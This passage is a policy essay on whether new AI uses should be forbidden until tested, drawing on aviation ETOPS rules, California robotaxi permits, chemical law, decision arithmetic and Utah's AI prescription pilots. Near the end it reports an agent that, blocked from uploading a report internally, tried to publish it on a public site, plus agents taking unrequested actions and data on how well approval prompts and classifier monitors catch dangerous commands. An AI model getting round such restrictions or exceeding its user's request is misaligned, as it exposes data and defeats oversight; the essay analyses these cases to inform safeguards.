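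From 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let airlines fly twin-engine planes more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport under a programme called ETOPS. It kept the old rule and used its existing power to grant deviations. In a 2003 proposal, the FAA wrote that it had "carefully controlled and monitored" the new flights. The first such passenger service was a TWA Boeing 767 flight from Boston to Paris on February 1, 1985, according to MiGFlug's *Engines Turn or Passengers Swim*.

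The limit rose to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988, according to Boeing's *ETOPS* (2018). Regulators sometimes allowed 15% more, which produced limits of 138 minutes and, for the Boeing 777 in 2000, 207 minutes. The FAA turned the programme into permanent rules in 2007. Airways magazine reports that the Airbus A330 received approval for 240 minutes in 2009 and the 777 for 330 minutes in 2011. In 2015 Air New Zealand used the 330-minute limit to fly from Auckland to Buenos Aires.

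Each extension depends on how often engines shut down in flight. For approvals based on service experience, FAA's *Appendix K* normally requires at least 250,000 engine-hours across all aircraft in the world with the same airframe and engine combination. For a limit of up to 120 minutes, these aircraft may average no more than 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours (one per 20,000) over 12 months. MiGFlug gives the stricter limits for longer distances.

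A short calculation shows why the limits get stricter. If an engine shuts down at a rate of λ per hour and the diversion takes t hours, the chance that the remaining engine also stops is about λt, as long as the failures are independent. These are the results for an engine that just meets the current standard:

| Permitted diversion | First allowed | Maximum shutdown rate | Chance of losing the second engine on the longest diversion |
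| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 minutes | 1985 | 1 per 20,000 engine-hours | 1 in 10,000 |
| 180 minutes | 1988 | 1 per 50,000 | About 1 in 17,000 |
| 240 minutes | 2009 | 1 per 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 330 minutes | 2011 | 1 per 100,000 | About 1 in 18,000 |

An aircraft with a 330-minute limit can therefore fly almost three times as far from an airport as one with a 120-minute limit. Its first engine failure is a fifth as likely, and it is also less likely to lose the second engine after the first fails.

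The calculation assumes that engine failures are independent, but they aren't always. Both engines use the same fuel, and one mechanic can make the same mistake on each. Longer diversions leave more time for problems unrelated to the engines, so the safety analysis in the FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) also covers running out of fuel, cargo fires and loss of cabin pressure.

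The minimum record of 250,000 hours is fairly small for the strictest standard. An engine type that just met the 120-minute limit would have about 12 shutdowns in that time, enough for a rough estimate of its rate. One that just met the strictest limit would have two or three, so it could pass or fail partly by luck.

Regulators disagreed about whether testing could replace experience. They had usually wanted 12 to 24 months of reliable service before an extension, according to Air & Space's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful*. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the 777 for 180 minutes from its first delivery in 1995, and the FAA agreed. European regulators held their own airlines to 120 minutes for a year. The 777's later extensions suggest the FAA had taken little risk, though one successful aircraft doesn't prove that tests can generally replace a service record.

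The FAA can also accept fewer than 250,000 hours if the applicant offers something to compensate, such as the engine's record on another aircraft. But a significant share of the experience must come from the new aircraft. An AI developer that relied on an older model's record would be making a similar argument, usually without a minimum requirement for experience with the new model.

Besides the aircraft's approval, each airline needs permission from its own regulator to fly these routes and has to meet requirements on maintenance and flight operations. A badly run airline can therefore lose that permission even if the same aircraft is reliable at other airlines.

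### Where and when a driverless car may drive

California's Department of Motor Vehicles approves driverless cars for particular conditions. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April 2026. A carmaker must test a driverless car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver, then for another 50,000 miles without one, before applying to offer it commercially.

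The application states the car's operational design domain. The maker must certify that the car can't drive itself outside the approved domain, so in principle a passenger or owner can't break the rule.

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker to get new approval before it adds a type of road or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 miles per hour, changes the hours of operation or removes a restriction such as one on fog. For most cars, the maker must also update its safety case and test for at least 25,000 miles on public roads throughout the intended domain. These triggers depend on where and how the car will drive, so they apply even if the software hasn't changed. Most AI safety frameworks have no equivalent triggers.

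The permits of Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, show how an approval can expand. In 2018 the California DMV let Waymo test cars with nobody at the wheel on roads with speed limits of up to 65 miles per hour. In 2021 it gave Waymo a permit to offer a commercial service. Until November 21, 2025, that permit covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south, according to CBS News. That day the DMV extended it to much more of the state, including Sacramento and San Diego.

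The wider permit, described in Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), covers every type of road, every speed limit, all hours and all weather except widespread snow or ice on the road. To carry paying passengers in the new areas, Waymo also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. The commission suspended its review to ask about children travelling alone and about power cuts, according to 凤凰网's *Waymo获批扩大自动驾驶出租车服务 涉及加州18个县* (2026), a Chinese news report. It approved the expansion on August 14, 2026, almost nine months after the DMV did. Maxwell's *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo planned to expand gradually, starting with San Diego.

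Three months later the DMV narrowed the permit. On November 5 three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo stopped its freeway rides in other states too.

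Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it reported more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. It resumed the rides later in the year, and the DMV concluded that its corrections had not worked. To return, Waymo has to show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

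The permit distinguishes types of road, so the DMV could close the freeways to Waymo without stopping its rides on city streets. But "freeway" was too broad a category, since it included construction zones that the cars couldn't reliably handle. Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but an average like that can hide poor performance in a rare situation. California's 2026 rules require makers to declare if their cars can't work reliably in certain conditions, including construction zones, but this helps only if the maker knows about the problem.

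Construction zones also show a limit of building the rule into the product. A car can stay inside an approved county by comparing its location with a map, but to stay out of a construction zone it first has to recognise one, which these cars failed to do.

### How well would these rules fit general-purpose AI?

In all four fields, regulators can describe most uses in advance. A pesticide label can list crops, and the FAA can state its limit as a number of minutes. Nobody can write a similar list of tasks for a general assistant. Even using the simplified count of 2,187 deployment contexts, a large company would pay about $180 million for a single model if each context needed an application as expensive as EPA's.

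Tools and permissions are easier to describe than tasks. A regulator could specify whether the chatbot may make payments, how much it may spend, and whether it may send messages to strangers. It could then use EPA's method and treat anything beyond those limits as a new use. As with the exception for lower pesticide doses, it could let customers lower a spending cap, but not raise it, without asking. This approach wouldn't work for the subjects people discuss with the chatbot.

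A measurable record is partly available. AI companies can collect experience much faster than airlines, since a popular chatbot has more conversations in a day than the minimum number of engine-hours the FAA requires. Deciding what to count is harder. Everyone on the flight deck knows when an engine has stopped, but a user may never discover that medical advice was wrong. Mistaken purchases are easier to count because customers tend to notice them.

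An AI system's record also goes out of date sooner than an engine's. Airlines use the same type of engine for decades, while AI developers often replace a model within months, and the new one may behave quite differently. Attackers also look for new weaknesses in AI systems, so a system may fail this year despite a good record last year.

General-purpose AI mostly lacks an independent body that can approve new uses. EPA, the FAA and the DMV can all forbid a use, but each also has a procedure for approving it. Without such a procedure, forbidding uses until they are approved amounts to banning them. No US agency has a general procedure for approving new uses of an AI assistant, and the EU will leave most conformity assessments to the providers. An AI company can approve uses of its own model quickly, but it also profits from them.

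Inspection is easiest when users are few and keep records, as with airlines, robotaxi companies and many commercial pesticide sprayers. Pesticide labels also bind home gardeners, but hardly anyone checks what they spray. Similarly, a regulator could inspect a bank or a hospital that uses an AI agent, but not millions of people using one at home.

When a model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can do some of this work for home users as well. It can log every payment and block those above a limit, which no pesticide company can do in a customer's garden. It can't do either for people who run published weights on their own computers.

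## When is it worth forbidding a use until it is tested?

EPA estimates that a large company spends about $82,500 to ask whether it may put a chemical to one significant new use. Whether a rule with costs like that is worthwhile depends on the value of the use, the likelihood and size of any harm, and how much a test would reveal. Combining these factors with simple arithmetic helps show where supporters of the two defaults disagree.

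### The basic calculation

Let b be the benefit of one use, p the probability that it does harm, and L the cost of that harm. The use is worth allowing if

b > p × L.

For an untested use nobody knows p, so the best available substitute is p̄, its average over the values it might have.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay suppliers' invoices. Each invoice it handles saves $2 of work, and a failure sends the money to a fraudster. Nobody has tested the agent on invoices. Going by similar agents, the company thinks there is a 95% chance that it fails once in a million tasks and a 5% chance that it fails once in a thousand. The average failure rate is

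p̄ = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000051,

or about one in 19,600. If a failure costs $50,000, the expected harm is about $2.55 per task and the company should refuse the use. If a failure costs $5,000, the expected harm is about $0.25 and the company should allow it. The answer changes when a failure costs about $39,000.

Nearly all the expected harm comes from the unlikely case, so the result depends on the 5% chance assigned to that case, which is a guess. If each failure costs $50,000, someone who put the chance of the worse failure rate at 3% would allow the use. If each costs $5,000, refusing makes sense only once that chance reaches 40%. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about whether to allow the use when failures are expensive, but should mostly agree when they are cheap. The company selling the agent profits from a low guess, which is a good reason to ask it for evidence.

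### What a test is worth

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose each failure costs $50,000 and a perfect test would reveal the agent's true failure rate. There is a 95% chance that the company learns the agent is reliable, allows it, and gains $1.95 per task. Otherwise it refuses and gains nothing. The average gain is $1.85 per task. Refusing without a test gains nothing, so a $1 million test pays for itself after about 540,000 tasks.

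The general formula for the value of a perfect test, per task, is

E[max(b − pL, 0)] − max(b − p̄L, 0),

where E is the average over the possible failure rates. The first term is the gain from deciding after the test, and the second is the gain from deciding now. Testing is worthwhile if this value, multiplied by the number of later tasks, exceeds the cost of the test and of any delay.

| Cost of a failure | Expected harm per task | Best choice without a test | Value of a perfect test per task | Tasks needed to repay $1 million |
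| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $0.05 | Allow | $0 | Never |
| $5,000 | $0.25 | Allow | $0.15 | 6.7 million |
| $50,000 | $2.55 | Refuse | $1.85 | 540,000 |
| $1 million | $50.95 | Refuse | $0.95 | 1.1 million |
| $5 million | $254.75 | Refuse | $0 | Never |

The test can change the decision only if a failure would cost between $2,000 and $2 million. Below that range, the use is worth allowing even at the worse failure rate, and above it, even the better rate is too high to allow the use.

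A default determines only whether a use is allowed until it is tested; whether to test it is a separate decision. If each failure costs $5,000, a company that expects tens of millions of tasks should pay for the test but let the agent work while the test runs. At 100,000 tasks a day, a three-month ban would forgo about $15.7 million in expected net benefit. If each failure costs $50,000, the same ban would avoid an expected net loss of about $4.9 million.

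If n independent test runs produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A use that gains b per run and loses L per failure is worthwhile only if its failure rate is below b/L, so showing that it is worthwhile takes about 3L/b runs without a failure. If b is $2, that means 7,500 runs when a failure loses $5,000, 75,000 when it loses $50,000, and 75 million when it loses $50 million. The runs also have to resemble real use, and in tests of AI agents they often have not. For the most dangerous uses, a company will usually do better to reduce the possible loss, for example with a spending cap, than to try to prove that failures are rare enough.

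### Harm that nobody can undo

So far, the company could stop using the agent whenever it learned something bad. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions that can't be reversed. They concluded that, in certain important cases, uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs reduces its net benefit and generally justifies some restriction on it.

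Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with a tract of land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent, and the later benefits of developing or preserving the land become clear only in the second period. If X is the later benefit of preserving the land and Y the later benefit of developing it, the value of keeping the choice open is

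E[max(X, Y)] − max(E[X], E[Y]).

The value of learning the facts before choosing can't be negative, because someone who chooses after learning them can do at least as well on average as someone who commits beforehand. Its formula has the same form as the one for the value of a perfect test, with waiting in place of the test. The result holds even for someone who doesn't dislike risk.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest equivalent in AI. Suppose publication brings $10 million of benefit in the first year. In the second year, there is an 80% chance of another $10 million and a 20% chance that criminals find a use for the model that does $60 million of harm. Publishing now has an expected value of $6 million (10 + 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60). But if researchers will know by the end of the first year whether the criminal use is possible, the developer can wait and publish only if it isn't.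 Waiting gives up the first year's benefit but raises the expected value to $8 million (0.8 × 10).

If the developer instead offered the model only on its own servers, with the same benefits, it could start now and stop after a year if necessary, for an expected $18 million. So the reason to wait is that publishing the model can't be undone. Harm can also be permanent even when the product can be withdrawn, as when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or a patient follows fatal advice.

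Fisher emphasises that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker learns something by waiting. The OECD likewise lists a chance to gather new information as a necessary condition, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If no one studied the AI model during the year's delay, the developer would lose $10 million and learn nothing. This argument therefore gives little support to a default-deny rule without testing. The simple economic model also allows only full development or none. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of its conclusions need modifying when people can develop by degrees, as AI companies often can.

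### The same mistake in every copy

If each failure costs $5,000, the invoice agent is worth allowing on average, but the actual result will be better or worse than the average depending on whether the agent is reliable. Suppose it pays a million invoices a day. If it is reliable, it fails about once a day. If it is unreliable, it fails about 1,000 times a day, which costs $5 million and brings $2 million in benefits, so the company loses about $3 million a day. If the company takes a month to notice, it will have lost about $90 million.

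A large staff of clerks, 5% of them as careless as the bad version of the agent, would have the same expected loss. But the loss would be steady, at about $255,000 a day, and a manager could find the careless clerks by comparing them with the others. Copies of one model, however, tend to share a fault. Stanovsky and colleagues write that human mistakes may be isolated, while AI errors "can scale silently and systemically".

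The average loss can understate the harm when losses are concentrated. A company with $30 million can't pay for $90 million of harm, so its customers bear the rest. If one hospital's systems fail, ambulances can take patients to another, but not if every hospital's systems fail at once because they rely on the same faulty agent.

People also pay to avoid rare large losses. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) gives the example of choosing between a certain loss of $20 and a 1% chance of losing $1,980. Most people prefer the certain loss, even though the gamble loses slightly less on average ($19.80). A regulator that shared this preference would refuse some uses that the basic formula allows, especially when one model does the same job for everyone.

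### When someone else bears the loss

The formula adds up everyone's gains and losses, but a company deciding for itself counts mainly its own. If a $50,000 failure falls on suppliers and the company ends up paying a tenth of it, the company's expected cost is about 25 cents per task, so it will allow the agent even though the total expected harm exceeds the benefit.

Making the company pay for all the harm would correct this if victims could find out what had happened and sue. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, argues that lawsuits and contracts may deal adequately with identifiable risks to a few people, but usually not with harm that spreads across whole communities or has complicated causes. A supplier will notice a missing payment, but someone who got worse medical care because a chatbot gave slightly bad advice may never find out.

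Sachs also argues that total welfare shouldn't be the only criterion. If a million people each gain $2 from an agent that ruins one stranger, total welfare may rise, but the stranger never agreed to the risk. Compensation partly answers this objection when the stranger loses money, but much less so when the harm is to their health.

### Using a default to get information

A default also affects how much people find out. In 1989 the law and economics scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner used the term "penalty default" for a rule that at least one party to a contract would dislike. Such a rule is meant to make a better-informed party reveal what it knows to escape the rule.

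Their best-known example is an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late with a broken crankshaft, and the court held that the carrier did not owe the mill's lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under that rule, a miller who could lose an unusually large amount has a reason to tell the carrier before handing over the shaft. The carrier can then take more care or charge more.

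Default-deny can have a similar effect on an AI developer, which knows far more about its model than a regulator does. It also gives the developer a reason to produce information that nobody has yet. Under default-permit, a developer can keep selling without looking for hazards, and if it does look, it may find one that it has to act on.

American chemical law shows how much the burden of proof can matter. The law long required EPA to justify restricting a chemical, and EPA needed two to ten years to finalise each rule ordering companies to run tests. Sachs reports that after 35 years, basic toxicity data existed for only a few thousand of the 84,000 chemicals on the market. He calls the companies' position "strategic ignorance", a phrase from the legal scholar Wendy Wagner. The threat of lawsuits probably further discouraged testing, since a study that revealed a danger could help a plaintiff.

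California's Proposition 65 reversed the incentive in 1986 without banning any product. Karkkainen (2008), in *Framing Rules*, explains that a business must adequately warn anyone it exposes to a chemical on the state's list of substances that cause cancer or reproductive harm, or risk penalties of up to $2,500 per violation per day. No warning is needed if the exposure is below a safe level set by the state, so companies wanted those levels set. They supplied so much research that, by Karkkainen's account, regulators set nearly 300 levels within a few months, far faster than federal agencies. The companies had a reason to favour studies that supported high limits, so the speed doesn't prove that the levels were right.

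The European Union went further with a rule known as "no data, no market". Companies that make or import ten tonnes or more of a chemical must submit basic safety data before selling it. But when regulators examined 184 submissions, about 90% lacked critical data, according to the University of Gothenburg's *REACH is too week and requires further data quality assurance*. *No data, no market… really?* finds that regulators and industry systematically compromise, partly because industry has more information and resources. A default that rewards companies for submitting tests will get them to submit tests, but ensuring the tests are good also takes staff who can recognise and refuse bad ones.

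If the tests needed to lift a ban are too expensive, companies will look for a way around them. US federal agencies must write a full environmental impact statement for projects with significant effects, which typically costs several million dollars and takes eighteen months to three years. Karkkainen's figures suggest that they complete only about 250 a year. In about 50,000 cases they write a short assessment concluding that the effects won't be significant. Karkkainen considers this partly a success, because agencies often redesign projects to keep their effects below the threshold. Similarly, an AI company might cap its agent's payments at $500 to avoid an expensive test. The public would learn less about the agent but would also face less risk from it.

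### Too many contexts to list

Supporters of default-permit can reply that a general-purpose model has too many contexts of use to list, so they can't all be tested. Wang and colleagues add that fine-tuning and prompting can make one model behave very differently on what seems to be the same task, so even a long list of tests would leave gaps. A default-deny rule that covered every new use would in practice ban most of them, including many with small benefits for a large number of people.

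This is a convincing objection to testing every context, but the calculation above doesn't require that. If the worst plausible failure would do little harm, a test can't change the decision, so the company can skip it. The company needs to know whether the system can spend money, delete files or send messages, and how much damage each could do, but it doesn't need to foresee whether people will ask for recipes or wedding speeches.

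Sorting uses by permission works poorly when the harm comes from the words alone, as with medical advice or instructions for making a weapon.

### Learning by use

Some facts can be learned only through use, because customers try things that no tester thought of, and real websites and payment systems behave in ways that simulations miss. If a company never lets an agent pay a real invoice, its estimate of the failure rate may never improve much. A temporary refusal can then become permanent for lack of evidence, and waiting has none of the value that Arrow and Fisher found in it.

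The argument supports limited use more than unlimited use. In the invoice example, 5,000 real tasks would almost settle the agent's true failure rate, because an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks has less than a 1% chance of completing them all without a failure. Even if each failure costs $50,000, the expected net cost of those tasks is only about $2,700, compared with $1 million for the test. There is a 5% chance that the agent is the unreliable kind, in which case the trial would lose about $240,000 on average. A company that can bear that loss should usually prefer a small trial to a ban or a general release.

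People learn much from a trial only if someone notices and records the failures. The chemical industry had decades of experience with tens of thousands of substances but produced hardly any safety data for most of them. People did eventually learn from using asbestos, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* notes that by the time scientists had established its link with lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

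### Unseen losses and Sunstein's objection

Patients can die because regulators are still reviewing a drug that would have helped them. Sunstein uses this delay, known as drug lag, as his most familiar example of how precaution can cause deaths. Usually nobody can identify these patients, whereas the family of someone killed by an approved drug may find out why they died.

A regulator is likely to hear too little about the harm its refusals do, and so may forbid too much. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that mistaken refusals are easy to notice because the person locked out complains, as an employee who can't open a file would. But a small business that would have used an AI agent to claim a tax refund won't complain if it has never heard of the agent. Sunstein also points out that people dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so they tend to neglect benefits that a rule prevents.

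More broadly, Sunstein criticizes a strong form of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible danger to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this principle "leads in no direction at all", because regulation creates risks too. If a country bans nuclear power as a precaution, it may burn more coal, which also kills people and warms the climate, so the principle would forbid both nuclear power and the ban.

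Sachs replies that critics have attacked an extreme version of the principle. In his version, the threat has to be serious, and whoever creates the risk must show that it is acceptable. A law could let a company do this by showing that the benefits exceed the costs, and the company could count the losses from refusal in that comparison. Drug approval already works much like this without paralysing medicine. Sachs also accepts that the principle shouldn't apply to every risk.

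Sunstein's objection is decisive against a rule that forbids anything that might do harm. Default-deny for AI payment agents doesn't have that problem, because it forbids one thing and leaves people to pay their bills as they do now. It may still be a bad rule if the agents would prevent more fraud than they cause. Sachs's reply doesn't remove this concern, because shifting the burden of proof to the company helps to get the evidence, but people still lose the benefits while they wait.

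Sunstein accepts weaker versions of precaution, under which a government can act without being certain of harm, and suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a restriction. This leaves open what to do about a new AI use for which there is no evidence yet.

### Users who go elsewhere

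Refusing a use doesn't always stop it, and people may turn to a riskier alternative. In 2001, the head of the EPA worried that some water companies couldn't afford to remove arsenic from public water. She had seen companies close, leaving people to dig wells with even more arsenic. Wang and colleagues describe a similar result in farming. EU rules covered crops genetically altered with one particular technique, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the rules covered.

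The same could happen if a careful AI company refuses to offer a payment agent and its customers choose a worse one. Suppose a rival's agent fails on one in 10,000 invoices and each failure costs $50,000. Each invoice it handles then has an expected net cost of $3, compared with 55 cents for the careful company's untested agent. If more than about 18% of the invoices would go to the rival, refusing to offer the untested agent does more harm than allowing it.

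The argument that forbidding a use sends customers to a worse rival depends on how many would switch and how much worse the rival is, and a company that wants to release its product has a reason to exaggerate both. Many customers would presumably keep paying invoices themselves. The argument is weaker against a law than against one company's policy, since a law can bind the rival too. It remains strong where the alternative is a model whose weights anyone can download, because the law will be hard to enforce against the people who run it.

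## What rules lie between forbidding and allowing?

A company that fears losing customers to a worse rival if it withholds its payment agent can first try the agent with 500 people and a $50 cap, instead of releasing it to everyone. For this to be a rule and not just a cautious launch, the company has to decide beforehand which uses need a trial and what results will widen or stop it.

### Sorting uses by severity and reversibility

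The company can start by asking how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it. Utah does this when it decides which AI products to exempt temporarily from a state rule. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* page explains that the office becomes less willing to test a use as the possible harm gets worse and harder to reverse. The office's medical pilots have so far excluded controlled drugs, emergency care and patients whose condition is unstable.

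A company could turn the same idea into a simple rule:

| Worst plausible mistake | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minor | Allow the use and keep records | Run a trial in which a person approves each action |
| Serious | Run a trial with a cap on losses | Forbid the use until tests on imitation systems support a trial |

Companies can often make an agent's mistakes easier to undo. The agent can move deleted emails to a folder that empties after 30 days, and hold each outgoing email for ten minutes before sending it. Its payment card can work only with sellers that give refunds.

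Tools have to be sorted by what they can do, which their names may not show. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a program that used a language model to sort tools by consequences such as spending, sending and deleting. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the program let through 14% of the tools it should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Yan concludes that it isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself. A company that adds only three tools to a chatbot can label them by hand instead.

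### Using a harder test to cover an easier use

A new use may not need its own trial if the company has already tested the system in a context at least as demanding. Pesticide law relies on this when it lets growers spray less than the label allows. Suppose each part of a deployment context has settings that run from easy to hard. A successful test in context t covers a use in context u if

tᵢ ≥ uᵢ for every part i,

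provided that making a part easier never makes the system less safe. A test with a $500 cap would then cover the same agent with a $50 cap. It wouldn't cover an agent with a $50 cap and twice as many steps, because one part has become harder.

This could save a lot of testing. If each of the seven parts had three settings in order of difficulty, one successful test with every part at its hardest setting would cover all 2,187 combinations. A successful test with every part at its middle setting would cover 128. But a system that failed the hardest test might still be safe in many easier contexts, and the company would have to test some of those separately.

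The weak point is the assumption that easier means safer, which no theory of language models guarantees. Some parts of a context also have no natural order, since a test in French is neither harder nor easier than one in Polish. Taking away a permission can backfire if the model looks for a way around the restriction. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, until a separate check blocked the attempt. Coverage is most convincing when software outside the model enforces the limit, such as a cap on payments, because the limit then holds whatever the model tries.

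### Fixing the terms of a trial in advance

If no existing test covers the use, the company can begin with a small trial. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, state law requires each sandbox agreement to specify how many people may use the product, who and where they are, what safeguards the company must keep running, and what it must tell users and report. A trial also needs a result that allows the next stage, an event that stops it, and a named person who decides. OpenAI followed a looser version of this approach when it restored limited access to its long-running model after a pause.

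The company should set these terms before it sees any results, because otherwise it can repeat the trial until the agent passes by chance. An agent that fails on average once in 10,000 tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. If the company runs ten such trials and reports only the best one, it has about a 40% chance of reporting no failures.

### How much does a clean record prove?

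The 3/n rule from the invoice example comes from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

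p ≈ 3/n.

A hundred clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, failure rates above about 3%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. With one failure in n runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it is about 6.3/n.

Small trials can't measure the low failure rates that matter for severe harm. If 500 people each make two purchases a week with the chatbot, they will make 30,000 in 30 weeks. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million would take 3 million purchases, or nearly 58 years at the same pace.

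The bound is also too low when runs resemble one another. Anthropic commissioned a prompt injection test in which outside testers tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, with the company's automatic check switched on. None of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded. If those attempts were independent, the bound on the success rate would be about 0.4%. If the ten attempts at each scenario nearly always have the same result, the test is closer to 72 independent runs, and the bound is about 4%. Neither bound applies to kinds of attack that the testers didn't try.

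Unnoticed failures weaken the evidence too. If users notice and report only one mistaken purchase in five, 30,000 purchases without a complaint rule out only error rates above one in 2,000. Attackers may also ignore a trial with 500 users, because they have much more to gain once ten million people have the feature. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the earlier runs are evidence about a different system.

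### Utah's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health announced that Utah had authorised its AI to prescribe acne treatment to new patients. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) explains that patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles, and receive a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The pilot has three stages:

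| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect | None stated |

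To move up a stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve in writing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy adds that the AI must not have missed a case where its rules required it to stop. The company must report a severe adverse event or a critical system failure within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

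One such rule allows a listed use and leaves everything else forbidden. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months and covers only the services in Nolla's proposal. The AI may prescribe certain creams and gels but no pills, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

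The pilot is too small to prove much about serious harm. If 100 patients have no serious adverse events, that puts the rate below about 3%, and 500 such patients put it below about 0.6%. That would be poor evidence of a heart drug's safety. But creams for mild acne seldom do serious damage, so the choice of drugs probably protects patients more than the statistics do.

The first stage's 95% target is also a rough filter. If each of the 100 patients counts as one case, an AI whose true rate of agreement is 93% has about a 29% chance of passing. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the AI is right, since it and the physicians could share a mistaken habit. In the third stage, sampling will find common problems but may miss rare ones. If the AI writes seven faulty prescriptions in a month and none causes a known side effect, a 10% sample has only about an even chance of including any of them.

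Utah had already used stages for a narrower task, renewing existing prescriptions. A system made by the company Doctronic has handled these renewals since January 2026. TechTarget reports that in the first results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, and that the physicians who reviewed its recommendations mostly agreed with them.

The state has since tightened the conditions for Doctronic's second phase. The pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medicines needs its own 250. This is a clear improvement, because 250 renewals of common blood pressure pills would provide little evidence about renewing antidepressants. Regulators took a similar approach to twin-engine aircraft, counting experience separately for each combination of airframe and engine.

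### Permissions inside agent software

Agent software applies defaults to individual actions. An allowlist lists the tools or commands that an agent may use without approval, and a deny rule lists those it may never use. For anything else, the software may prompt the user to decide. A spending limit allows payments up to a certain amount and either blocks larger ones or requires approval for them.

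Approval prompts work only if people read them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these prompts led people to stop paying close attention. Users approved 97% of them, which doesn't prove carelessness by itself, since most of the commands were probably harmless, but an experiment gives better evidence.

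Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a request to run a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than usual. Anthropic also benefits if customers let its agent work for longer without interruption. Even so, the failure rate is far too high for a company to treat an approval prompt as a reliable safeguard.

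An automatic check, in which a classifier reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have raised the total to 89.6%. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for most individual and team customers. If it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session and Claude can't make progress, the software goes back to asking the user, who may be no more attentive than the testers were.

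People from outside the software industry did somewhat better when Yan asked 113 of them to supervise a simulated agent through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages. People who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of these. Others set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, and blocked only about 40%. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about.

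Some of those approvals may have been sensible. Almost everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind. The simulation involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison between groups is less reliable than the share of people who chose "ask".

Many prompts also give users too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the software had approved actions automatically, for instance because the user had switched off the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

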